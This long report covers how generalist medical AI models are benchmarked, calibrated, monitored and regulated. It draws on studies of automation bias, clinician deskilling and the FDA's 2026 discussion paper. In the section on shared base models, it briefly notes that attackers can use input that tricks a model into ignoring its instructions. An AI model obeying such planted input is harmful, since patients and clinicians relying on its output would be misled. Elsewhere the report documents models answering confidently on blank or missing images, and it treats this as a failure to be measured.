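*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven current systems on 32 unusual cases from real patients, which its developers consider suitable for a surgical trainee. Experts passed 47 of the 224 answers, or 21%. No system passed more than 8 of the 32 cases, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol passed 5. The gap between a perfect MedQA score and a 21% pass rate shows how much results depend on the choice of cases. There is no human score on the same 32 cases, so it is unclear how far behind doctors these systems are.

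### Calibration

A doctor can work safely with a model that is often wrong if its confidence shows which answers to check. Researchers measure this match, the model's calibration, by grouping the answers by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 55 are right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.125.

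A model that reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to check. Calibration can also be good on average but poor on particular tasks. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on 80 common cases and 20 rare ones, and gets 72 of the common cases and 8 of the rare ones right. It is right 80 times out of 100, so it appears perfectly calibrated, but it is right on only 40% of the rare cases. Developers of a model that takes any request would have to check calibration task by task, which brings back the problem of the 300,000 cases.

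Medical language models do badly on this measure. According to Tang and Chen, studies have repeatedly found that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right, whether the model states that confidence in words or researchers calculate it from token probabilities. They suggest that training models to follow instructions raises accuracy but also inflates confidence. They improved calibration by limiting the model to a list of permitted answers, but this method can't handle free-text reports.

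Developers can also correct a model's confidence after training. *Temperature scaling* divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen using labelled cases, which lowers inflated probabilities without changing the top answer. *Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a set, such as "pneumonia or fluid overload". The developer sets a cut-off so that, on labelled cases, the set contains the right diagnosis 90% of the time. That rate is guaranteed for new patients only if they come from the same population as the labelled cases, and a new kind of request breaks that condition.

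Even a well-calibrated confidence score needs interpretation. Hekler and Buettner point out that one physician may accept a confidence of 0.7 and another may not. Most systems also combine two kinds of uncertainty in one score, so a doctor who sees 0.6 can't tell which kind it reflects. One kind comes from the case itself, such as a blurred scan or a disease that varies a lot between patients. More training data won't reduce it, and the doctor has to accept the risk or order another test. The other kind arises when the model was trained on few similar cases, and then the doctor should ask a specialist or ignore the model.

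### Declining to answer

A simple way to test whether a model declines when it should is to give it no usable image. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced breast X-rays with a blank image, an unrelated photograph or nothing, and included "none of the above" among the answers. When asked how suspicious the X-ray looked, the general-purpose models InternVL and Qwen chose "none of the above" 75–100% of the time. Lingshu, a medical model, chose it only for the unrelated photograph. MedGemma, also a medical model, hardly ever chose it.

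Results from the second version of RadLE support the same conclusion. The Decoder reports that open-weight and medical models tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand to a radiologist. Medical fine-tuning may contribute to the problem, because a model is never trained to decline if every training question comes with an image and an answer.

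A model that refuses every difficult case is safe but useless, so researchers have to report how many cases it answers along with its accuracy on them. Most benchmarks give no credit for refusing when the answer is uncertain, so they reward developers whose models guess.

Developers can also add a check outside the model. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study of heart-imaging models in which a controlling program also asks each question in different words and without the image. If the answer stays the same with no image, the program treats it as unsupported. The combined system stopped describing missing images and kept its diagnostic accuracy. The check requires several model runs per question, and it catches only answers that ignore the image, not misinterpretations of a real scan.

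### Warnings for untested uses

Moor and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model should warn users when a request goes beyond the uses it was tested for, instead of confidently inventing an answer. Current models generally give no such warning. Hekler and Buettner describe a model validated for skin images that receives a pathology slide and interprets it in the same fluent, expert language, so a doctor can't tell from the wording that nobody has checked this ability.

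Parts of such a warning would be easy to build. Ordinary code can read the type of scan from the image file and the patient's age from the record, and compare both with a list of tested uses. The request is harder to check because it is free text, so a second model has to work out which task it describes. Suppose users make 1,000 requests a day, 50 of them outside the tested list. If the second model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, users get about 92 warnings a day, about half of them false, and no warning for five untested requests. Kenyan clinicians ignored many of their tool's red alerts even though most were sound, so users may soon ignore a warning that is wrong half the time.

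The list of tested uses also can't cover everything that can go wrong within each use. It may include the question "Does this X-ray show pneumonia?", but the patient may have a rare infection that no test case included.

A hospital could block requests that are not on the list. That would make the model much easier to validate, because developers could test each permitted task as they would test a specialist device. But the product would then be a bundle of specialist functions sharing one model, and it could no longer take on new tasks, which was the main attraction of the 2023 proposal.

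### From benchmark to routine care

One study is not enough to show whether a model is fit for use, so models are usually tested in stages. Each stage exposes patients to more risk than the one before, and a model that performs badly can be stopped before the next stage.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark on stored cases | Whether the model can do the task at all, and which model does it best | Whether it works on the hospital's own patients |
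| Silent running, in which the model processes live cases but staff do not receive its output | Accuracy and speed on consecutive local patients | What clinicians would do with the output |
| Prospective study with users | What people ask, how they respond and whether the tool fits the working day | Whether patients would have done as well without it |
| Randomised trial | Whether care or health improves for the patients and tasks in the trial | Rare harms, other tasks and later versions |
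| Monitoring in routine use | Rare harms, new uses and changes over time | What caused a change |

Silent running suits a fixed request, such as "draft a report for every X-ray". Northwestern's screening for collapsed lungs worked this way. Silent running suits a chatbot less well, because nobody is typing questions to it. The hospital would have to replay questions that staff had asked elsewhere, but real users would change their next question depending on the chatbot's answer.

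The prospective stage therefore matters more for a generalist model than for a specialist one. It gives developers the log of real requests they need for the sampling approach, and it can reveal practical problems that accuracy tests miss. Google's program for detecting diabetic eye disease did very well in validation, but Hekler and Buettner note that poor image quality, unreliable internet connections and awkward workflows held it back in clinics. They also argue that studies should compare doctors using AI with doctors working alone, because testing AI against doctors doesn't reflect how hospitals would use it.

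Few products have gone through the whole sequence. Only 22 of 521 AI devices authorised in the United States had been through a randomised trial, according to an analysis cited by Hekler and Buettner. Trials of generalist models have an extra limitation because they measure the average effect of whatever users happened to ask. A good result for diagnosis and prescribing would not show that the same model gives good advice on surgery.

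Developers may also replace the model before the trial ends. Testing each new version on the same set of cases can show whether any ability has got worse, as one of MedGemma's did between versions. The hospital has to keep those cases private so that they do not end up in training data.

After release, a hospital could have experts check a random sample of outputs every month. With 300 outputs, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6% would raise the expected number of errors from 6 to 18, which reviewers would probably notice. A rise from 1% to 2% would raise it from 3 to 6, which could easily be chance. Monitoring on this scale catches large failures in common tasks. To find a failure in a rare task, the hospital would have to sample rare requests at a higher rate, which requires a record of what users asked.

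## How errors reach patients

Tests before release and monitoring afterwards will not find every fault in a generalist model, so clinicians will receive some wrong outputs. A wrong output harms a patient only if the clinician fails to catch it and it changes the patient's care.

Errors often get past the clinician. In 58% of the cases where reviewers found harmful advice from the early version of AI Consult, the tool in Penda Health's Kenyan clinics, that advice ended up in the final notes. These errors do not always cause harm, because a patient may not take a wrongly prescribed drug or may recover anyway. In surgery, an error may affect the patient immediately. The disputed TruDi reports allege that a wrong position on a screen misled surgeons during operations.

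### What models get wrong

The table gives four common errors, with rates for output that no clinician had edited.

| Error | Example | Rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | A report mentions a lung nodule that is not there, and the patient has a needless CT scan | 0.3% to 17.4% of reports included information a single X-ray can't provide, depending on the model | Lim and colleagues |
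| Omission | A report describes a collapsed lung but not the signs that trapped air is pressing on the heart | 12.7% of MAIRA-X reports, 8.0% of radiologists' reports | Sharma and colleagues |
| Wrong side | A report places fluid around the left lung when it is around the right | No separate rate; all wrong sentences together affected 12.3% of MAIRA-X reports | Sharma and colleagues |
| Outdated or wrong comparison | A report calls a shadow "unchanged" because it matches last year's X-ray, although it is larger than last week's | MedGemma 1.5 misjudged the change between two X-rays in 34.3% of cases | Google |

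Some of these errors are harder to find than others. A reader can check an invented nodule or a wrong side against the image, but has to open the earlier scans to spot an outdated comparison. If the text omits a finding, the reader has no statement to check.

Unjustified confidence was a major weakness of the models tested on Radiology's Last Exam. It can make any of these errors harder to catch, because a wrong answer stated confidently reads like a right one.

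Error rates also depend on who counts the errors. In the MAIRA-X study, only one of the three reviewers noticed more than 80% of the errors that anyone flagged. The three most senior radiologists then reviewed every case flagged for a critical error and decided by majority. The share of reports with a critical error fell from 4.6% to 3.1% for MAIRA-X and from 3.0% to 1.2% for the radiologists' original reports. MAIRA-X's rate was then about 2.6 times the radiologists' rate, up from 1.5 times.

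### How many errors the reader must catch

A draft with more errors than a radiologist's own report can still lead to a better signed report if the radiologist corrects enough of them. The number of critical errors left in each signed report is:

errors left = d × (1 − c) + a

The number of critical errors in a final report depends on how many are in the draft, what share of them the reader catches, and how many new ones the reader adds. Sharma and colleagues found 0.06 critical errors per MAIRA-X draft and 0.03 per original report, written without a draft. In 10,000 reports, that is 600 errors in the drafts and 300 in the originals. If the reader adds no errors, they must catch at least half of those in the drafts to do no worse than the original reports.

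If the reader adds 0.01 errors per report, for example by deleting a true finding, that makes 100 new errors. The reader must then catch 400 of the 600 draft errors, or two-thirds. The confidence interval for the 0.06 figure runs from 0.04 to 0.07, which would put the break-even point anywhere from 25% to 57%. The senior radiologists' stricter count, of faulty reports instead of individual errors, would put it at about 61%.

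A reader's average catch rate can hide how many omissions the reader misses. Suppose half the critical errors in the drafts are omissions, and a reader catches 80% of the false statements but only 20% of the omissions. The reader catches 50% overall, which is just enough to break even, but most of the errors left in the signed reports are missed findings. The break-even point would also be higher for groups of patients whose disease the model misses more often, unless radiologists miss it more often too.

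Sharma and colleagues warn that a radiologist editing a MAIRA-X draft may approve it too soon and never look for what it left out. They did not measure how many errors radiologists catch when they edit these drafts.

### Why the answers are hard to check

One person can usually check a specialist device's answer. If a program classifies a tumour from a biopsy slide, a pathologist can look at the same slide. Moor and colleagues expected a generalist model to combine scans and slides, and to reply with a diagnosis, a recommended treatment, and a justification that includes images, statistics and references. They suggested that a panel of radiologists, pathologists, oncologists and other specialists might be needed to judge such an answer.

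Suppose a model uses a CT scan, a biopsy slide and blood tests to name a type of lung cancer, then recommends a drug and cites a trial of it. If the model has misread the slide, the drug may suit the cancer it named but not the one the patient has. An oncologist who checks only whether the drug suits the named cancer will approve it. Errors also become more likely as an answer gains parts. If each of five parts is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right only 77% of the time.

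Hospitals already hold meetings of several specialists for complicated cancers, but they can't hold one for every answer a model gives, so one clinician will often have to judge evidence from outside their own field. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, suggests that people are most likely to accept a wrong answer in this situation. It reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often.

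### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias by deliberately giving clinicians some wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

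| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If readers caught draft errors at that rate, MAIRA-X's drafts would add critical errors to signed reports. But the study tested ratings on a fixed scale, not free-text reports, and used a preset error rate of 12 in 40.

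Training physicians to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

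If the entire loss came from the three cases with planted errors, each piece of wrong advice lowered the result by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows the effect of wrong advice compared with right advice, but not whether the physicians would have done better on their own.

Warnings can recover some of the loss. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. One group also received ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light colour based on ratings by three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true gain could be as small as 1.4. The colour helps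 only if the three models don't make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found a smaller effect. Experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. In 29 others, correct advice led an expert to change a wrong one. Time pressure did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right.

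Clinicians also reject good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians working with AI did better than those with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. Six of the eight readers in the study of 35 bedside chest X-rays reported low trust in the model, according to EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting*. A warning that makes clinicians distrust every output would therefore reduce the benefit of the AI.

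Most of these experiments used prepared cases with many more errors than a working product should make. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, provides some reassuring evidence from real care. Software did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who did not. This is good evidence that physicians did not copy the assessments wholesale, but such a test could easily miss a few cases in which a physician accepted a wrong suggestion.

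### What links and highlighted regions solve

Moor and colleagues proposed that models link their claims to supporting passages in the literature, so that clinicians could check the claims faster. A doctor can follow a link to confirm that a guideline exists and is current, but still has to judge whether the passage supports the answer for this patient.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions. After answering each question alone, they received CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

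When most raters judged that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found no support. But citations could also mislead physicians. In cases where CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who found no support in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported CORA kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

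A cited passage can cover the right disease and drug without supporting the model's answer. For example, a model might recommend the standard dose of a drug for a patient with kidney failure and cite a guideline that gives that dose for adults. Even if the guideline is real and quoted accurately, the dose may be dangerous for this patient.

The finding is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians may have rated CORA's citations more highly because it had already persuaded them, rather than being persuaded by the citations. The study also had no group that received answers without citations. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that flag weak search results, distinguish a source that proves an answer from one that only covers the same topic, and require a check before the physician changes an answer.

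Highlighted image regions have similar limits, because they can make a wrong finding easier to check but also more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which heat maps made radiologists quicker to accept both right and wrong diagnoses. *AI Consilium* summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

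### Loss of skill

A clinician's ability to catch a model's errors depends on being able to do the task without help. If regular use of AI weakens that skill, clinicians could catch a smaller share of errors over time, even if the model does not change.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced a specialist AI tool for spotting polyps. The centres used the tool on some days and not on others, and the study compared examinations done without AI in the three months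 before and the three months after its introduction.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. On days with AI in the later period, the rate was 25.3%. Comparing AI days with non-AI days in that period would therefore suggest that AI helped, although both rates were below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way.

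The study can't show that AI caused the drop. The centres also became much busier, going from 795 examinations in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from waiting lists. Doctors with more patients may have spent less time looking, but the study had no data on inspection times. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, which could partly be a return to its normal level. All 19 doctors were experienced, and the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

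Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that when a tool takes over part of a task, doctors may shift their attention to the rest, which is safe only if they keep enough skill to work without the tool. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The Polish team replied that their study was a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive result.

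Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
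|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, a drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but the results don't rule out a smaller one. There is less evidence about the inexperienced doctors, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

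A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), analysed 4,712 matched patients and also found no decline in detection during examinations without AI. Its doctors alternated between rooms with and without AI, so they kept practising unaided. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team writes that the studies differ too much in length, population and method for a firm conclusion. All the studies tested a specialist tool for one task. A generalist model that helps with scans, notes and prescribing could affect several skills at once, but these studies can't show whether it would.

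### One model behind many products

A single fault in a foundation model can also reach many patients. Moor and colleagues warned that any failure in a base model would spread to the applications built on it. For example, AI Consult and the heart-disease system HetMedAgent both use GPT-4o. If GPT-4o confused two drugs with similar names, both systems could make the same mistake.

Checking one product against another is less useful when they share faults. Suppose a hospital has three AI tools that each miss a certain rare finding 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If they share a base model and fail on the same cases, all three miss it 10% of the time, and a doctor may take their agreement as confirmation that the finding is absent.

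A shared fault can also be too rare for any one hospital to notice. A fault that affects 0.1% of reports causes 10 errors a year in a hospital that produces 10,000 reports a year, but 10,000 errors a year across 10 million reports. Attackers can also exploit shared weaknesses with input that tricks a model into ignoring its instructions.

An update to a base model can introduce a new fault into every product built on it at the same time. If a company replaces the base model without notice, the product's name and screen may stay the same while its errors change. The hospital's earlier tests and its doctors' knowledge of where the model tends to fail then no longer apply. New versions can lose abilities, as MedGemma 1.5 did. Google published that result, but a hospital that does not know about an update has no reason to repeat its tests. There is little published evidence on how often unannounced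 updates have harmed clinical products.

A hospital can avoid surprise updates by running a fixed version of an open model on its own computers. Chanda and colleagues chose the open model Llama-4 Scout for their physician study partly for this reason. The fixed version keeps its faults until the hospital replaces it, and it may be weaker than the best commercial model. On questions from recent case reports, with the same search system, Llama 4 scored 62.2% and GPT-5 scored 80.5%.

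## Regulation and responsibility

A hospital that runs a fixed version of a model on its own computers still needs to know what it may lawfully use the model for. Regulators in the United States and Europe decide this product by product, authorising each device for a stated purpose rather than certifying a model as generally competent.

### Why intended use fits a generalist badly

UpDoc, a diabetes app the FDA cleared in December 2025, has a typical intended use. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the app gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions for taking insulin, following a plan their own clinician set. Patients need a prescription, and those with type 1 diabetes should not use it.

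Almost all of the FDA's review of a device follows from its stated intended use. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. UpDoc's maker compared the app with d-Nav, an older insulin-dosing system with the same intended use. The FDA accepted this comparison, along with software documentation and usability tests, and required no clinical study. In its clearance letter, the FDA noted that the maker must file a new submission if it makes a major change to the intended use.

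A developer can't easily write a statement of intended use for a generalist model. If the statement were "answers questions about a patient's images and records", no older device would have the same purpose, and the developer would have to show that the model is safe for requests nobody has listed. If it were "drafts reports on adult chest X-rays", the developer could test the product properly, but the software would have to reject a child's wrist X-ray. Moor and colleagues wanted doctors to find new uses for the model after release, but a regulator would regard each one as a new intended use that nobody has reviewed.

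American doctors may use an authorised device for a purpose outside its intended use, but the maker may not promote it for that purpose. A generalist model strains this arrangement because doctors would routinely use it for untested purposes.

### Clearing a foundation model for a fixed list

Companies currently get around the problem by putting a foundation model inside a product that does a fixed set of tasks. In early 2025 the FDA cleared a program from the Israeli imaging company Aidoc that uses Aidoc's foundation model to flag rib fractures on CT scans. In January 2026 Aidoc announced clearance for a version that checks abdominal CT scans for 14 urgent findings. DeepHealth, owned by the American imaging chain RadNet, followed in September 2026 with a chest X-ray product that also uses a foundation model and is authorised for a fixed list of findings.

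A product limited to 14 findings needs 14 sets of test cases, which is expensive but possible. The developer still gains from the foundation model, because each additional finding needs fewer labelled scans than it would for a model trained from scratch. Users gain less, because they cannot ask about any other finding. By the definitions used here, the product is therefore a specialist device, however general the model inside it is.

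### Where report drafting stands

A list cannot cover everything in a drafted report, because the report can mention anything visible in the image. The FDA has so far given companies in this field *breakthrough designations*, to Aidoc in June 2026 and to the Australian company Harrison.ai in November. These designations are for devices that could improve the diagnosis or treatment of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. They give the company more contact with FDA reviewers and priority when it submits its evidence. The company still has to submit that evidence, and the designation does not allow it to sell the product.

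No drafting product appears to have got further than this by December 2026. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive in September that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. (*Generative AI* means models that produce new content, such as text or images.)

In June 2026 UpDoc announced that its app was the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models", according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. The FDA's decision summary describes a "Conversation Service" but does not mention a language model. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearances, notes that the public record doesn't identify any underlying model or its version, or explain how it was validated.

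The two accounts can both be true if the health department counts only devices that use generative AI for their medical function. In UpDoc, the language model handles the conversation, while conventional software calculates the insulin dose from the clinician's rules and always gives the same dose for the same inputs. The FDA also approved six categories of change in advance, such as adding languages, which the company can make without a new submission as long as the dosing logic stays deterministic.

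This design prevents the language model from inventing a dose, but the dose can still be wrong if the model passes on the wrong numbers. If a patient says "it was 180 yesterday and 80 today" and the model swaps the two readings, the software will apply the right rule to the wrong reading. Innolitics identifies this extraction step as the main risk. UpDoc is therefore a precedent for language models that talk to patients, but a weak one for models that write findings or choose treatments.

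### Tools that hospitals build themselves

Northwestern's radiologists were signing AI-drafted reports in 2023, although no generative device was on the market, because their health system had built the model for its own use. The FDA mainly regulates companies that sell devices, and it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Its rules also exempt licensed practitioners from registration and premarket notification if they make a device solely for use in their own practice. Because the exemption is written for practitioners, it is unclear how far it applies to a model serving 12 hospitals.

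As a result, a large academic health system can use a drafting tool that a small hospital cannot buy, and it decides for itself what safety evidence to collect. Northwestern collected and published a good deal of evidence, but this arrangement does not require other hospitals to do the same. Northwestern could not sell its model to other hospitals on the same basis.

### Software that falls outside device rules

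American law excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must advise a health professional who can independently review the basis for the advice, and it must not analyse medical images. A tool that drafts reports from X-rays is therefore not excluded. A tool that compares a doctor's typed notes with guidelines might be, depending on how far it directs the doctor. Ambient scribes mostly count as administrative software, although a scribe that suggested diagnoses would be harder to classify.

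Many companies deliberately keep their products outside regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". In 2024 the glucose-sensor company Dexcom added generative wellness advice for its users and said the feature needed no premarket submission. The FDA has opened a pilot, TEMPO, that lets companies gather real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

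General-purpose chatbots are the largest gap in regulation. Their makers do not present them as medical devices, so the FDA does not review them, although millions of people ask them about symptoms. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, considers this one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. States have moved first on mental health. Steptoe reports that Illinois banned therapy provided by AI in August 2025, that Rhode Island followed in June 2026, and that Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed psychiatrists.

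### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and the agency states that it proposes no policy change and sets no expectations for future submissions. The FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. Many companies had expected draft guidance, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, followed by an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later. Formal rules for generative devices could take as long.

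#### The risk grid

The FDA's suggested grid has two axes. The first is how independently the software acts: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, or acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

In the FDA's examples, as described in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed strep throat is at the top of the independence axis, but a mistake would usually do limited harm. Software that by itself starts the orders for clot-dissolving treatment in a stroke is just as independent, but it ranks higher because the drug can cause fatal bleeding. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain also ranks high, even though the software only gives information.

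The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not lower the risk. Patient-facing software might rank as higher risk than software for professionals because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. Reviewers would look at whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general information and end with instructions to the patient. Sending too many people to hospital would count as a harm, as would sending too few.

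The grid suits single-function products much better than generalist ones. A chatbot that one patient asks about poison ivy and the next about chest pain falls at both ends of the harm axis. Its developer could test it to the standard for its most dangerous use, which would be expensive, or block dangerous questions, which may be impossible to do reliably in free text. Drafted X-ray reports pose the same problem, because an omission can be minor, such as a healed rib fracture, or fatal, such as a collapsed lung.

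Covington also notes that the FDA does not explain how the grid relates to its existing device classes, how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or which generative functions count as devices. The last gap matters most to developers, who can avoid review altogether if their function is not a device.

#### Examining software like a doctor

The FDA suggests evaluating generative devices much as the medical profession evaluates doctors, with exams, supervised work and periodic checks. The first part of this evaluation is *benchmarking*, a large set of tests done without patients.

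| Group | What the tests would cover | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty | The software reassures a patient whose breathing is getting worse |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | It ignores poor kidney function when working out a dose |
| Generalisability | Consistent answers, performance across patient groups | It changes its advice when the patient rewords the question |
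| Agentic conduct | Planning, noticing tool errors, stopping for human approval | It sends a prescription after a failed allergy check |

The FDA would test the finished product as users receive it, including its prompts and safeguards, not just the foundation model. Developers would set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Judges, including any language models used as judges, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model developer. Refusing too many reasonable questions would also count as a failure.

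The second part is *clinical confirmation*. The FDA names five methods, in increasing order of rigour:

1. Run the software on stored data from real patients.
2. Run it silently on live cases.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

A low-risk product might need only the first or second. When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with the consensus of a clinician panel or with a median clinician in practice.

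This structure is sensible and covers much more than medical exam questions, which most published benchmarks don't go beyond. But it works only if a model's results on some tasks carry over to others, and the Spanish exam results give reason to doubt that. The FDA also acknowledges that public test sets may have leaked into training data. It is considering whether independent bodies could maintain shared tests, which would let reviewers compare products directly. Those bodies would have to keep the tests secret and regularly replace them.

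In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), device-regulation specialist Adrienne Lenz makes the more basic objection that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for verification and validation, which every device maker already does. Pass marks normally come from a specification of what the device must do, but the FDA does not discuss how a developer should write one for software with such varied outputs.

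#### Monitoring after release

In the paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Developers would repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of real outputs and watch for falling performance. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring.

Innolitics strongly favours this trade, which its author proposed to an FDA committee in 2024. A study done months before launch tests one version on one population, while monitoring after launch can catch failures that nobody predicted. The trade also delays a large cost until a company has revenue, so the consultancy's clients would benefit.

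Patients are exposed to the system while the monitoring gathers evidence, and reviews of sampled outputs mostly catch large failures in common tasks, so the trade is more defensible for strep throat than for stroke. Lenz adds that the FDA has long formally allowed such trades but in her experience has been reluctant to make them, and that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority.

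Changes to the product also need controls, which range from keeping internal records to asking the FDA's permission before each change. An approved change plan, such as UpDoc's, covers changes the developer can foresee. It doesn't help when the base model's supplier updates the model without notice, and the FDA asks how device makers should detect such updates.

#### Base models and agents

Device makers often know little about the foundation models they build on. The FDA suggests that a model's developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential *master file*, with information such as the source of the training data, known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own submissions without reading it. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this in MedTech Dive to a gel capsule maker giving the FDA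 a secret recipe that a drug company's application relies on.

A master file would not authorise the model for any use. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have limited incentive to disclose, and medical devices are a small market for a company selling a general-purpose model. Device makers may have more influence through contracts that fix the model version and require notice of changes.

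The FDA has no separate plan for *agents*, systems that carry out several steps and use other software on their own. It asks whether they need extra evaluation, since people have fewer chances to intervene. A system that fetches a patient's history, calculates a score and drafts an order may make a mistake at the first step, but the clinician sees only the order.

### What the replies asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) describes submissions from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

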